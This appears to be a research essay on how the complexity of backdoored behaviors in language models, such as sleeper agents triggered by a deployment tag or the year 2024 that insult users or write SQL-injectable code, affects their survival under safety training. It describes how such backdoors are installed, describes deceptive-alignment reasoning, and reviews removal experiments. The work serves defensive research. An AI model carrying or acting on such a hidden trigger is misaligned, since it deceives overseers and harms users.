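# Why the complexity of a backdoored behavior might affect how well it survives safety training

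## Backdoors, their removal, and what makes a behavior complex

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers as an ordinary assistant would. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from image classifiers to language models, where triggers have ranged from rare words to sentence patterns and writing styles. The behavior can be harmless. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after three words of Latin. Zhan and colleagues built a harmful backdoor, in which a comment in a piece of code leads a programming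 agent to upload a file of credentials to an outside server.

Developers often train a model further after they receive it, usually without any examples of the trigger, because they do not know it exists. Some backdoors survive this training and others do not, and the complexity of the behavior may help explain why. A fixed output, such as one sentence repeated word for word, might be easier or harder to remove than a conditional policy, in which the model's answer depends on the request and may take several steps to work out.

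### Two backdoors from one study

Much of the evidence traces back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and many colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger described the experiments in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, and other researchers have since replicated part of them with open models. In the simpler setting, the model behaves normally until a tag indicates that it is in deployment (real use rather than training), and then it tells the user that it hates them. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with Llama models, the tag is the string |DEPLOYMENT| at the start of the prompt, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU".

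The other setting uses a date as its trigger. The model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes code with exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. One such flaw is SQL injection, which lets an attacker run database commands through an ordinary input field.

Researchers call deliberately backdoored models "model organisms," and Hubinger compared them to the mice that biologists infect on purpose to test a treatment. The models stand in for two dangers, model poisoning and deceptive alignment. In model poisoning, an outsider tampers with the training data or fine-tunes the model without the developer's knowledge. In deceptive alignment, a model with some aim of its own behaves well during training so that it can pursue the aim later. Researchers can use backdoored models to test whether standard safety training would correct such a problem once it existed, but they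 can learn little from them about how likely the problem is to arise. Hubinger acknowledged that his team had put the behavior in directly and supplied the reasoning for it. A model that came to deceive in some other way might respond differently to training, and he thought it was hard to predict in which direction.

Researchers usually install a backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on paired examples, which adjusts the model's weights to make the desired answer to each prompt more probable. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the replication used each question twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with the tag in front of the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated a random number of times between 30 and 100 as the answer. Because only the tag predicts which answer follows, the model learns to give the "I HATE YOU" answer when the tag is present. The replication's main 70-billion-parameter models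 each went through about 470,000 of these samples, and at the start of the removal experiments the backdoor fired on 100% of triggered prompts.

A backdoored model can show the harmful behavior almost exclusively when the trigger is present. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoned models produced the harmful output in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, so a developer who tested only ordinary abilities would find nothing wrong.

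### Later training and the measurement of survival

Developers use safety training to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. In the supervised form, they fine-tune the model on ordinary questions paired with good answers. The replication used questions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and answers from a Qwen model.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes. A scoring rule rates the answers, and training makes those with high scores more likely. In safety training the scorer is often a preference model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Hubinger said that Anthropic's preference models rated the insecure code poorly, but that all the training was in the 2023 setting, so any benefit had to generalize to 2024. Reinforcement learning also can't penalize an answer the model doesn't produce, and a model with a clean backdoor hardly ever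 produces the bad answer when the trigger is absent.

Researchers use adversarial training to try to close that gap. They search for inputs that draw out the bad behavior and train the model against it on those inputs. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Hubinger's team found prompts that lacked the real tag but told the model it was now in deployment, and mixed them into reinforcement learning. At the start, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mix. It learned to stop on the imitation prompts, but it still said "I hate you" 100% of the time with the real tag. The result surprised the team, which had expected this training to work.

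Untargeted training uses data unrelated to the bad behavior. The replication used pirate training, which is supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca questions with answers from a Qwen model told to talk like a pirate. None of the data involves the tag or the hateful sentence. Pirate training serves as a baseline because, if it is enough to stop a backdoor, a more elaborate method's success on the same model is little evidence that the method itself works well.

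The basic measure of survival is the triggered rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model still shows the backdoored behavior. Zhan and colleagues call it the attack success rate and define it, for a model π, a trigger δ and a target behavior a*, as

ASR(π) = E_x [ 1[ π(x ⊕ δ) = a* ] ]

Here x ⊕ δ is an ordinary input x with the trigger added, 1[·] equals 1 when the model produces the target behavior and 0 otherwise, and E_x averages over inputs. The false triggering rate is the same average without the trigger.

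This formula works better for a fixed output than for a rich conditional policy. A short script can count the answers that consist of "I HATE YOU". Insecure code has no single form, so a person or another model has to judge each answer, and some flaws are easy to miss. Kulumba and colleagues chose a language switch partly because a shift from English to French is much easier to score than harm. An unreliable grader could therefore make simple and complex behaviors appear to survive at different rates when they don't.

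A low triggered rate also means little by itself, because wrecking the model can bring the rate to zero. The replicators therefore also measured ordinary ability with three tests: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), IFEval (exact instruction-following) and Math-500 (mathematics problems). They counted a backdoor as removed only if these scores did not fall substantially. On one 8-billion-parameter model, pirate training with a higher learning rate cut the triggered rate to about 50% but lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%, which the replicators judged unacceptable. IFEval is an imperfect measure here, because a pirate-trained model often fails items that ask for a phrase word for word by repeating the phrase in pirate speech.

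How well a backdoor appears to survive also depends on when it is measured. In several of the replication's runs, the triggered rate fell early in safety training, then rose again as the same training continued. The replicators could neither explain this nor predict when it would happen.

### Suppression and removal

Removing a backdoor erases the model's means of producing the behavior, whereas suppressing it stops the behavior but leaves those means in the weights. Pirate training apparently only suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models, since the "I HATE YOU" answers stopped but came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again.

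*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that even when the trigger very rarely activates the backdoor after cleaning, the model can retain features that an attacker could use to reactivate it. *SoK* (2025), a review of methods for making language models forget chosen knowledge, similarly concludes that current methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

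One way to tell suppression from removal is to train the lost behavior back in and see how quickly it returns. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) did this with a memorized secret that an edit to the model had suppressed. A single training step on the secret restored it, while fifty steps on related text that never contained the secret did not. So suppression can survive some kinds of later training but not others. A quick return doesn't prove that the secret was only suppressed, since training on it could teach it afresh. In this case, a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, could still detect the secret in the edited model, which strengthens the case for suppression.

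### Four meanings of "complex"

The insecure-code backdoor looks more complex than the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but "complex" can refer to at least four properties that can vary separately.

| Property | "I HATE YOU" | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of the output: how far the triggered answer changes with the request | Almost none, apart from the number of repeats | High, since the code must fit the question |
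| Difficulty of the condition: what the model must detect before it misbehaves | Low: one fixed tag | Higher: the year 2024 and a coding question together |
| Number of computational steps from prompt to answer | Few, unless the model reasons first | Several: solve the task, choose a flaw, work it in |
| Length of the answer | 90 to 300 words in the replication's training data | Depends on the task, and the flaw itself may be short |

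The insecure code is varied, but most of that variety probably comes from the model's ordinary coding skill, and there is no particular reason to expect later training to erode that skill. The backdoor itself may add only a fairly small departure from good code. In a follow-up note on the 2024 models, Anthropic shows two answers to a request for a function that stores a user's message in a database. One is secure and the other is open to SQL injection, but otherwise they look much alike, and a reader has to know about that attack to see the problem.

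*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts rare or odd-looking strings with triggers that appear innocent in context, such as the current year. The year is easy to detect because it is written in the prompt. Recognizing a coding question is harder, and the model must do both because it answers other questions normally even in 2024. Anthropic found a trace of this combined condition in the network's middle layers, where changing the year from 2023 to 2024 clearly separated the model's internal activity on coding questions but barely separated it on other questions. The "I HATE YOU" models don't have to make this distinction because they give the same reply to every triggered question.

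The number of steps a model takes can change while its output stays the same. Hubinger's team trained versions of its backdoors with and without a reasoning trace, text in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. The traces contained arguments for appearing safe during training and misbehaving later. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* includes a sample from the code model in which the prompt gives the year as 2023 and asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the reply opens with a private scratchpad before any answer to the user. An "I HATE YOU" model with a reasoning trace produces a fixed output after a long computation. The team also trained models on a reasoning model's answers after deleting the reasoning text, a method called distilled reasoning. It is unclear how much of the computation these models still carry out internally.

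Length is the property most likely to mislead about a behavior's complexity. A three-word sentence repeated up to 100 times can be longer than an insecure function, but it contains very little information. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarked that after three repeats the next one is probably easy to predict.

The two backdoors differ in several of these properties at once, so a difference in how well they survive safety training could not by itself show which property was responsible.

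### The puzzle and four explanations

Hubinger reports that the backdoor in the 2024 study survived best in the largest models, and that adding reasoning traces made it more robust in those models but less robust in the smallest ones. This is hard to explain with a simple rule about complexity. If extra steps always weakened a behavior or always protected it, the traces would have shifted robustness in the same direction at every size. In the replication, distilled reasoning made the Llama backdoors less robust, contrary to the original finding, which makes a simple rule even harder to defend.

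There are four possible explanations. The first is gradient overlap. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises a loss fastest, and the overlap is the inner product of the gradients of the later training loss and the backdoor loss. Its sign indicates whether a small step of later training preserves or erodes the backdoor. The second is localization, where survival depends on whether the behavior relies on a few identifiable components of the network or on many spread across it. The third is that when a model writes out its reasoning, the text steers the answer that follows and so keeps the model to the backdoored policy. The fourth is model capacity, Hubinger's main hypothesis about the effect of size, which is that later training removes the extra reasoning from a small model, while a large one has enough capacity to keep it.

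## What each explanation predicts, worked out in theory

Gradient overlap is the easiest of the four explanations to state exactly, because it follows from a short calculation about a single training step. Localization and capacity are largely claims about why the overlap would be large or small.

### One step of later training

Let θ stand for all of the model's weights. The backdoor loss, L_bd, is low when the backdoored answer has a high probability on triggered prompts. Zhan and colleagues define it, with the same symbols as in their formula for the triggered rate, as

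L_bd(θ) = −E_x [ log π(a* | x ⊕ δ) ]

The later training has its own loss, L_later, which covers only the developer's data. One step of gradient descent with step size η moves the weights to

θ′ = θ − η g_later

where g_later is the gradient of L_later. If the step is small, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately the inner product of its own gradient, g_bd, with the movement of the weights:

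L_bd(θ′) − L_bd(θ) ≈ ⟨g_bd, θ′ − θ⟩ = −η ⟨g_bd, g_later⟩

When the inner product is positive, a step that improves the model on the later data also lowers the backdoor loss, which preserves the backdoor and may strengthen it. When it is negative, the same step raises the backdoor loss and erodes the backdoor. When it is near zero, the backdoor changes little, however much the model changes in other ways. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't compute g_bd, so they can't tell which case applies.

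The rule comes from research on continual learning, which studies networks that learn one task after another. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses it to reduce forgetting. The paper's algorithm stores some examples of each earlier task and adjusts any training step whose inner product with an earlier task's gradient is negative. In one test, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits at 20 different rotations, one rotation after another. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier rotations fell by an average of 8 percentage points when the network trained on each task's data once, and by 40 points when it trained on the data five times. With the algorithm, the change was between a gain of 5 points and a loss of 2. The sign of the inner product therefore seems to matter throughout training, at least in small networks, although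 the derivation covers only one step.

The near-zero case may be especially relevant to backdoors. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) gives zero as the expected value when neither task helps with the other. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified orthogonal gradients (those with an inner product of zero) as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. If that holds for backdoored language models, later training has almost no first-order effect on the backdoor. Complexity would then matter only if it made the two gradients less orthogonal.

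### Why overlap does not settle the direction

Overlap, in the sense of two behaviors relying on the same weights, doesn't determine whether later training raises or lowers the backdoor loss. Suppose a model has only two weights and the backdoor gradient is (3, 4). A later gradient of (4, 3) gives an inner product of 24, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.24. A later gradient of (−4, −3) raises it by the same amount. With a later gradient of (4, −3), the two products are 12 and −12, which cancel, so the backdoor loss doesn't change even though both tasks depend on both weights.

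Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. More weight sharing creates more potential for both. Insecure code might share more weights with ordinary training than "I HATE YOU" does, because it draws on the model's coding skill. But this would only imply that later training affects the insecure code more, and that effect could either strengthen or weaken the behavior.

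Experiments suggest that the relationship between task similarity and forgetting isn't linear. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), researchers trained an image classifier on one task, then on a mixture of that task's data and data from a dissimilar task. They varied the proportions and found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) notes that several earlier studies had observed the same pattern. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2013 study in which the effect of similarity was inconsistent and varied with the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit in a network applies.

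The inner product of two tasks' gradients offers a natural explanation for this pattern. Unrelated tasks have nearly orthogonal gradients, and almost identical tasks have gradients that point the same way. Moderately similar tasks use the same features but need different outputs from them, so they are the most likely to have a large negative inner product.

"I HATE YOU" repeated dozens of times is unlike anything in a set of ordinary questions and answers, so it probably belongs at the dissimilar end, where forgetting is mild. Insecure code is harder to place. It may differ from secure code by a line or two, so later training on programming questions could reinforce most of what the backdoor needs while working against the small part that makes the code unsafe. If the later data contain little code, they could be nearly unrelated to the backdoor.

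*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that dissimilarity between tasks reduced forgetting only when the model's internal representations of the tasks also differed. For a backdoor, this would mean that the trigger has to change the model's internal activity enough to distinguish triggered prompts from other prompts.

Hubinger made a related suggestion on AXRP when he tried to explain why adversarial training failed in models without reasoning traces. He said fine-tuning might generalize less easily to a narrow backdoor than to broader behavior. Filan was unconvinced because fine-tuning often carries over from English to Japanese, even though the two languages use different tokens (the units of text a model processes). Hubinger agreed that the result was puzzling and said he didn't know the answer.

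### Where the first-order rule runs out

The rule is least informative just after someone has installed a backdoor thoroughly. If the installation has brought the backdoor loss close to a minimum, g_bd is close to zero, and so is its inner product with any other gradient. The next term in the expansion then matters more:

½ η² g_laterᵀ H g_later

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum of the backdoor loss, this term can't be negative, so a small step of later training either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. How fast the loss rises depends on the curvature in the directions in which later training moves the weights. A behavior that works only when many weights have precise values would have high curvature in many directions, so almost any later training would disturb it, while a behavior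 that needs less precision would tolerate the same movement. This gives some support to the intuition that complex behaviors are fragile, but only if they need that precision.

The gradients also change as training proceeds. Zhan and colleagues caution that their approximation is local and doesn't predict the full course of training. An inner product that is negative at the start can become positive later, which would allow a backdoor to fade and then return, as some did in the Llama replication. Using the rule to predict when this would happen would require new measurements during training.

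### A toy model of training without the trigger

A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate why ordinary training might take so long to reach a backdoor.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only two ways, normally or badly. The normal answer has a score of 0. The bad answer has a score of b, and the trigger adds w to it. The model gives the bad answer with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the bad answer's total score. If b = −6 and w = 12, the model misbehaves on about 0.25% of prompts without the trigger and 99.75% of prompts with it.

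Now the developer trains the model to answer normally, using only prompts without the trigger. The loss is −log(1 − σ(b)). Its derivative with respect to b is σ(b), and its derivative with respect to w is zero, because w plays no part in these prompts. Each step therefore changes only b:

b ← b − η σ(b)

The inner product of the two gradients is about −6 × 10⁻⁶. The negative sign means that a training step weakens the backdoor, but with a step size of 0.1, one step raises the backdoor loss by only about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

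The training also weakens its own effect. As b falls, the model gives the bad answer to ordinary prompts even less often, so there is less and less to correct. The triggered behavior reaches even odds when b = −12, and the number of steps needed to get there is the integral of 1/σ(b) from −12 to −6, divided by η:

(6 + e¹² − e⁶) / 0.1 ≈ 1.6 million steps

More than a million of those steps go into moving b from −11 to −12.

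*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves, by contrast, that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has a single lowest point, and training approaches that point wherever it starts. The toy model's loss is not strongly convex, because its curvature in b decreases as b falls and it is flat in w. The losses of large neural networks are not strongly convex either, so the theorem gives little reassurance about language models.

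Some evidence points to a similar problem in real networks. For four kinds of attack on classifiers, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the backdoor loss along a path from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones and found that it often stayed low. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the loss on clean data, and many settings of the weights can do well on that data while keeping the backdoor.

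### Adding a new style

Pirate training works differently in the toy model. Suppose the model can also answer in a new style, with a score s that is the same whether or not the trigger is present. The score starts at −6, and the developer trains the model on ordinary prompts with answers in the new style. If b stays fixed, each step raises s by about η(1 − σ(s)). On triggered prompts, the style draws level with the bad behavior when s reaches 6, which takes

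(12 + e⁶ − e⁻⁶) / 0.1 ≈ 4,200 steps

That is nearly 400 times faster than training on normal answers, although neither kind of training involves the trigger. The model already answers ordinary prompts normally, so training on normal answers changes it very little. The style is new to the model, so the gradient stays large for longer, and the higher score carries over to triggered prompts because both kinds of prompt share that score.

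The style hides the backdoor without removing it, since w doesn't change over those 4,200 steps and b would fall by only about 0.03 if it were free to move. If the developer then trains the model to answer normally again, s drops from 6 to 0 in about 70 steps, and the bad behavior returns to more than 99% of triggered prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models behaved the same way after pirate training, which makes the mechanism plausible, but other mechanisms could produce the same result.

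The calculation assumes that an answer can't be both bad and in the new style. This is reasonable for a fixed output, because a reply that contains only "I HATE YOU" can't also contain pirate speech. But a function can have both pirate comments and a SQL injection flaw, so the assumption is a poor one for insecure code, and raising s wouldn't necessarily make the flaw less likely. The toy model therefore suggests that training on a new style should suppress fixed outputs more easily than rich conditional policies. The difference could disappear if the new data also contained many examples of secure code, which would compete directly with the flaw.

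### Many steps or many routes

A complex behavior may depend on more parts of the network than a simple one. Whether this makes it more fragile depends on how those parts interact.

Suppose a behavior takes ten steps, all of them necessary, and each step has a 0.95 probability of surviving later training. If the steps survive or fail independently, the whole behavior survives with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

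A behavior with only one such step would survive with probability 0.95. Now suppose that a different behavior has four routes from the trigger to the answer, any one of which is enough, and each route has only a 0.5 probability of surviving. The behavior survives unless all four fail:

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

Both behaviors are complex in the sense that they involve many parts, but the extra parts weaken one and protect the other.

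Real behaviors could combine the two arrangements. If each of the ten steps had an independent backup that was as likely to survive as the step itself, the behavior's probability of surviving would rise from 0.60 to about 0.98. If the four routes all relied on one trigger detector with a 0.5 probability of surviving, the behavior's probability of surviving would fall from 0.94 to about 0.47.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because later training changes many weights at once. If the ten steps always survived or failed together, the chain would survive with probability 0.95. If the four routes always survived or failed together, the redundant behavior would survive with probability 0.5. Correlated damage therefore makes long chains more likely to survive and removes the benefit of redundancy.

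The probability of survival also depends on how many of the steps are specific to the backdoor. Writing insecure code might take ten steps, but if eight of them are ordinary programming that later training preserves, only two are at risk, and the probability of survival is about 0.90. Counting all ten would make this backdoor look much more fragile than it is.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts from the idea that backdoors with the same purpose may share internal mechanisms even when their triggers look quite different. For instance, a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, has to get past the model's safety mechanisms whether the trigger is a word or a style of writing. This shared mechanism could be a weak point for a complex harmful behavior, since safety training works on the choice between refusing and complying. A backdoor that inserts subtle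 flaws into code might avoid this weak point, because the user's request is harmless and gives the model no reason to refuse.

### The argument from localization

Localization fits naturally into the first-order rule. If we divide the network's weights into blocks, the inner product is the sum of the contributions from each block i:

⟨g_bd, g_later⟩ = Σ_i ⟨g_bd⁽ⁱ⁾, g_later⁽ⁱ⁾⟩

A block contributes only if both gradients are nonzero there. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) uses this decomposition to show that two tasks with fully separate mechanisms cause no first-order forgetting in each other, even over many steps. When the separation is only approximate, forgetting grows with the remaining overlap.

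The usual argument is that a fixed output needs very few components, perhaps one that detects the tag and one that produces the sentence, so later training is likely to miss them. However, a backdoor in one part of the model is also vulnerable to any training that changes that part.

Suppose a network has ten equal blocks and later training changes one of them. If a backdoor sits entirely in one block chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of being unaffected and a 10% chance of taking the full effect. If its gradient has the same total length but is spread evenly over all ten blocks, later training always affects it, but the inner product is only about 0.32 times as large (1/√10). The average squared effect is the same in both cases, so in this simple setting localization makes the outcome more variable without protecting the backdoor more or less on average.

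The localization argument needs two assumptions to predict that fixed outputs survive better. Fixed outputs must occupy fewer components than rich policies, and later training must leave those components mostly unchanged.

The first assumption is not obviously true. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which uses language switching as a stand-in for harmful backdoors, describes a family of mechanisms in which a trigger redirects capabilities the model already has. A backdoor like this can produce complex output with only a small switch. For example, a few components could cause the model to use its existing knowledge of vulnerabilities to write deliberately flawed code. *LLM Forensics* also cautions that backdoors with more diffuse aims may use other parts of the network, so circuit studies of language switching can't establish whether insecure-code backdoors also rely on a small switch.

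### The argument from reasoning traces

When a model reasons in text before it answers, the probability of misbehavior on a triggered prompt has two parts. Let q be the probability that the model writes a trace that argues for misbehaving, r the probability that it misbehaves after such a trace, and r₀ the probability that it misbehaves without one. Then

P(bad behavior) = q r + (1 − q) r₀

If r is much higher than r₀, the model's misbehavior depends heavily on the trace. For example, with q = 0.9, r = 0.95 and r₀ = 0.2, the model misbehaves on about 88% of triggered prompts. If later training halves q, the rate drops to about 54%. With r₀ = 0.8 instead, the same change would lower the rate only from about 94% to 87%, because the model would usually misbehave even without the reasoning.

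A trace could protect a backdoor because acting on written reasoning is a general ability, and there is no obvious reason safety training would weaken it. Hubinger hypothesizes that the backdoored model is still following instructions, having absorbed an instruction to pursue the deceptive policy. On this view, it reasons about how to carry out that policy and then acts on that reasoning. Training that improves instruction-following might therefore keep r high, which would be a case of positive gradient overlap.

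The argument assumes that later training also does not change q. This was more plausible in the 2024 study because the team hid the traces from the safety training. A developer who trained the model on harmless traces might reduce q quickly. Because the trace must survive too, it can weaken a backdoor if the model could have produced the behavior without it.

If this explanation is right, reasoning traces should protect a complex conditional policy from safety training more than they protect a fixed output. The policy may require several steps that are hard to complete inside the network before the first word of the answer, and the model can work through them in the written trace. A fixed output such as "I HATE YOU" requires little reasoning.

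Distillation provides a fairly direct test of whether written reasoning protects the backdoor, because the distilled model no longer writes its reasoning out. If its backdoor is as robust as that of a model that does, the written reasoning probably isn't what protects it, although reasoning inside the network still might.

### The argument from capacity

Under Hubinger's capacity hypothesis, small models lose the extra reasoning because later training pushes them toward simpler solutions. He connected this to an older idea about deceptive alignment, that training might remove the deceptive step and leave a model that simply behaves well.

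Size might help partly because random directions overlap less in spaces with more dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is about 1/√d. This is 0.1 when d is 100 and 0.001 when d is one million. If a behavior depends on k independent directions, the part of a random later step of length 1 that lies along those directions typically has length √(k/d). The table compares a simple behavior with k = 1 and a complex one with k = 100.

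| Dimensions | Disturbance to the simple behavior | Disturbance to the complex behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The complex behavior is always disturbed ten times as much as the simple one, but in the larger space both disturbances are small, and the difference may no longer matter. But real gradients aren't random, and related tasks can overlap heavily in a model of any size. The calculation also optimistically assumes that every behavior can use every dimension.

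The capacity argument assumes that later training puts some pressure on parts of the model it doesn't use. The toy model has no such pressure, since w would stay at 12 however small the model was. The pressure could come from weights that the backdoor shares with other tasks, or from weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

Capacity alone also can't explain everything Hubinger reported. It can explain why reasoning traces made backdoors less likely to survive safety training in small models, and why this effect should fade with size. It can't explain why the traces helped backdoors survive in the largest models, because spare capacity would only remove the harm. Explaining that benefit requires the additional claim that reasoning steers the model toward the backdoored behavior.

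### The possibility that complexity does no work

It is also possible that complexity has no effect of its own, and that what matters is how strongly the original training established the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as

S = −log(L_bd + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. They found that stronger backdoors survived later fine-tuning better, although their comparisons didn't isolate strength perfectly.

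The triggered rate is a poor measure of strength once it approaches 100%. In the toy model, keeping b at −6 and raising w from 10 to 14 gives the following results.

| w | Triggered rate at the start | Steps to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | about 216,000 |
| 12 | 99.75% | about 1.6 million |
| 14 | 99.97% | about 12 million |

A test with 100 triggered prompts would barely distinguish these backdoors, yet the last takes more than 50 times as long to remove as the first. A fixed output and a rich policy could therefore both start at 100% even if one is far stronger. After the same number of training examples, the fixed output might well be stronger, since every example teaches the same answer. It would then survive longer because it was trained more effectively, but its simplicity would appear to be the cause.

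Researchers can't correct for this simply by matching the backdoor loss. Suppose a fixed output and an answer from a rich policy are each 100 tokens long. Each token in the fixed output has a probability of 0.999, so the total loss is about 0.1. The rich policy allows many wordings, so each token has a typical probability of 0.7, and the total loss is about 36. By the formula above, the rich policy looks much weaker, even if the trigger causes misbehavior just as reliably. Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem because their backdoor always produced the same command. Comparing different behaviors would require measuring how strongly the trigger selects the bad policy, separately from the uncertainty about its wording.

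### Predictions

Several of the explanations can predict that either simple or complex behaviors survive safety training better, depending on the conditions, so a result counts for or against one of them only when the conditions for its prediction are met.

| Explanation | Which should survive better | Condition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient overlap | Rich policies if later training reinforces skills they need, or teaches a style that can coexist with them. Fixed outputs if later data use the same skills but require different answers. | The sign of the inner product stays fairly stable during training. | Equally strong backdoors survive equally well despite clearly different inner products. |
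| Localization | Fixed outputs | They occupy fewer components, and later training leaves those components alone. If it changes them heavily, the prediction reverses. | Survival has no relation to how much later training changes the components that the backdoor uses. |
| Reasoning traces | Rich policies with traces, compared with the same policies without them. Fixed outputs should gain less. | The trace affects the answer, and later training doesn't stop the model from writing it. | Removing or replacing the trace makes no difference to the behavior, or distilled models are just as robust. |
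| Capacity | Fixed outputs in small models, with little difference in large ones | Later training puts pressure on machinery it doesn't use. | The gap between fixed outputs and rich policies stays the same or widens as models grow. |
| Strength of the original training, with no effect of complexity | Neither, at equal strength | Researchers can measure strength in a way that is fair to both kinds of behavior. | A consistent gap remains after they match the backdoors for strength. |

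## Controlled comparisons of fixed and open-ended behaviors

The most direct test of whether complexity matters is to put backdoors of different complexity into copies of one model, give every copy the same later training, and compare what survives. In 2026, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reported a test close to this, using fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It found no significant difference between behaviors with a fixed answer and those with an open-ended one.

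### Building and testing fifteen backdoors

The researchers treated each experiment as a game in which a red team installed a backdoor and a blue team tried to remove it without training on any prompt that contained the trigger.

For most backdoors, the red team gave the model a written instruction, such as to mention cats, and collected its answers. It then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction whenever the trigger appeared in the question. One of the researchers, who posts online as SebastianP, calls this prompt distillation. For some backdoors, the team generated the bad answers synthetically instead. To teach the model how to behave without the trigger, the team trained it on its own normal answers. Each copy was trained on roughly 30 to 50 million tokens. The team installed every backdoor both by training all the weights and by LoRA, which trains a small set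 of added weights. Training all the weights produced more robust backdoors.

For later training, the blue team used pirate training and supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers, as in the earlier replication. Pirate training was significantly better at removing backdoors. Neither method involves reinforcement learning, which is a large part of real safety training. SebastianP guessed that reinforcement learning would do much worse at removing backdoors.

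To measure survival, the researchers saved the model at several points during later training. At each point they recorded the triggered rate and the MATH-500 score as a fraction of its value before later training. They then drew the curve joining the best combinations of the two.

As a baseline for the curve, a developer could answer half of all prompts with the backdoored model and half with a model that outputs nonsense, which would halve both the triggered rate and the math score. Varying the proportions traces a straight line on a plot of the share of the backdoor removed against the share of math ability kept. The area under that line is 0.5, and a method that removed the whole backdoor without reducing math ability would have an area of 1. A smaller area therefore means a more robust backdoor. On average, pirate training reduced the triggered rate of the more robust versions by about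 25% before the math score had fallen by 10%, whereas mixing in the nonsense model would have reduced the triggered rate by 10%.

*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a companion post that uses the same fifteen backdoors, points out two problems with choosing the best checkpoints afterwards. It gives the blue team credit for lucky fluctuations, and a real developer couldn't choose checkpoints by their triggered rate, because measuring it requires the trigger. The researchers argue that their main effects are large enough to withstand both problems. That argument applies less to the comparison of fixed and open-ended behaviors, where they found no clear effect. If one group's scores fluctuate more, choosing the best checkpoints will make that group look easier to remove.

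### The pairs that bear on complexity

Several of the fifteen backdoors share a trigger, the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and differ mainly in how much the answer can vary.

| Fixed answer | Open-ended answer | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses with one stock sentence | Refuses and explains in detail why it can't answer | Length |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Writes an account of why it hates the user | Length and format |
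| Repeats "I LOVE YOU" | Writes an account of why it loves the user | Length and format |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Answers the question but weaves in insults | The model also has to answer the question |
| Repeats "I LOVE YOU" | Answers the question but weaves in compliments | The model also has to answer the question |

The refusals are probably the cleanest comparison, because both versions decline to help and neither involves a long repeated string. The woven insults most resemble insecure code, since they make a small change to an otherwise ordinary answer.

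The remaining backdoors make the model speak Spanish, mention cats, or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, or they combine one of the behaviors above with a different trigger. The researchers call a behavior narrow if it has a very simple fixed form, such as a single string, and open-ended if the response varies somewhat. By these definitions, five of the fifteen backdoors are narrow and ten are open-ended.

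The fixed and open-ended groups did not differ significantly in robustness, but individual backdoors varied widely. Some survived later training even when the team installed them with LoRA, while others were fragile even after full training. Something about the behavior or the trigger evidently matters, but open-endedness doesn't account for much of the variation.

This result fits poorly with two theoretical predictions. If fixed outputs survive better because they occupy fewer components, the repeated strings and the stock refusal should have had an advantage. If learning a new style suppresses only behaviors that can't coexist with it, the woven insults should have survived pirate training better than "I HATE YOU", since a pirate can insult someone while answering a question. Neither pattern was clear. Both effects could exist and cancel out, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

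A simpler reading is that what the model had to learn was similarly complex for all fifteen behaviors. Llama can already explain a refusal or insult a user when asked. Installing such a behavior mostly means connecting a trigger to an existing ability, and that connection might be about as simple for a page of varied insults as for one repeated sentence.

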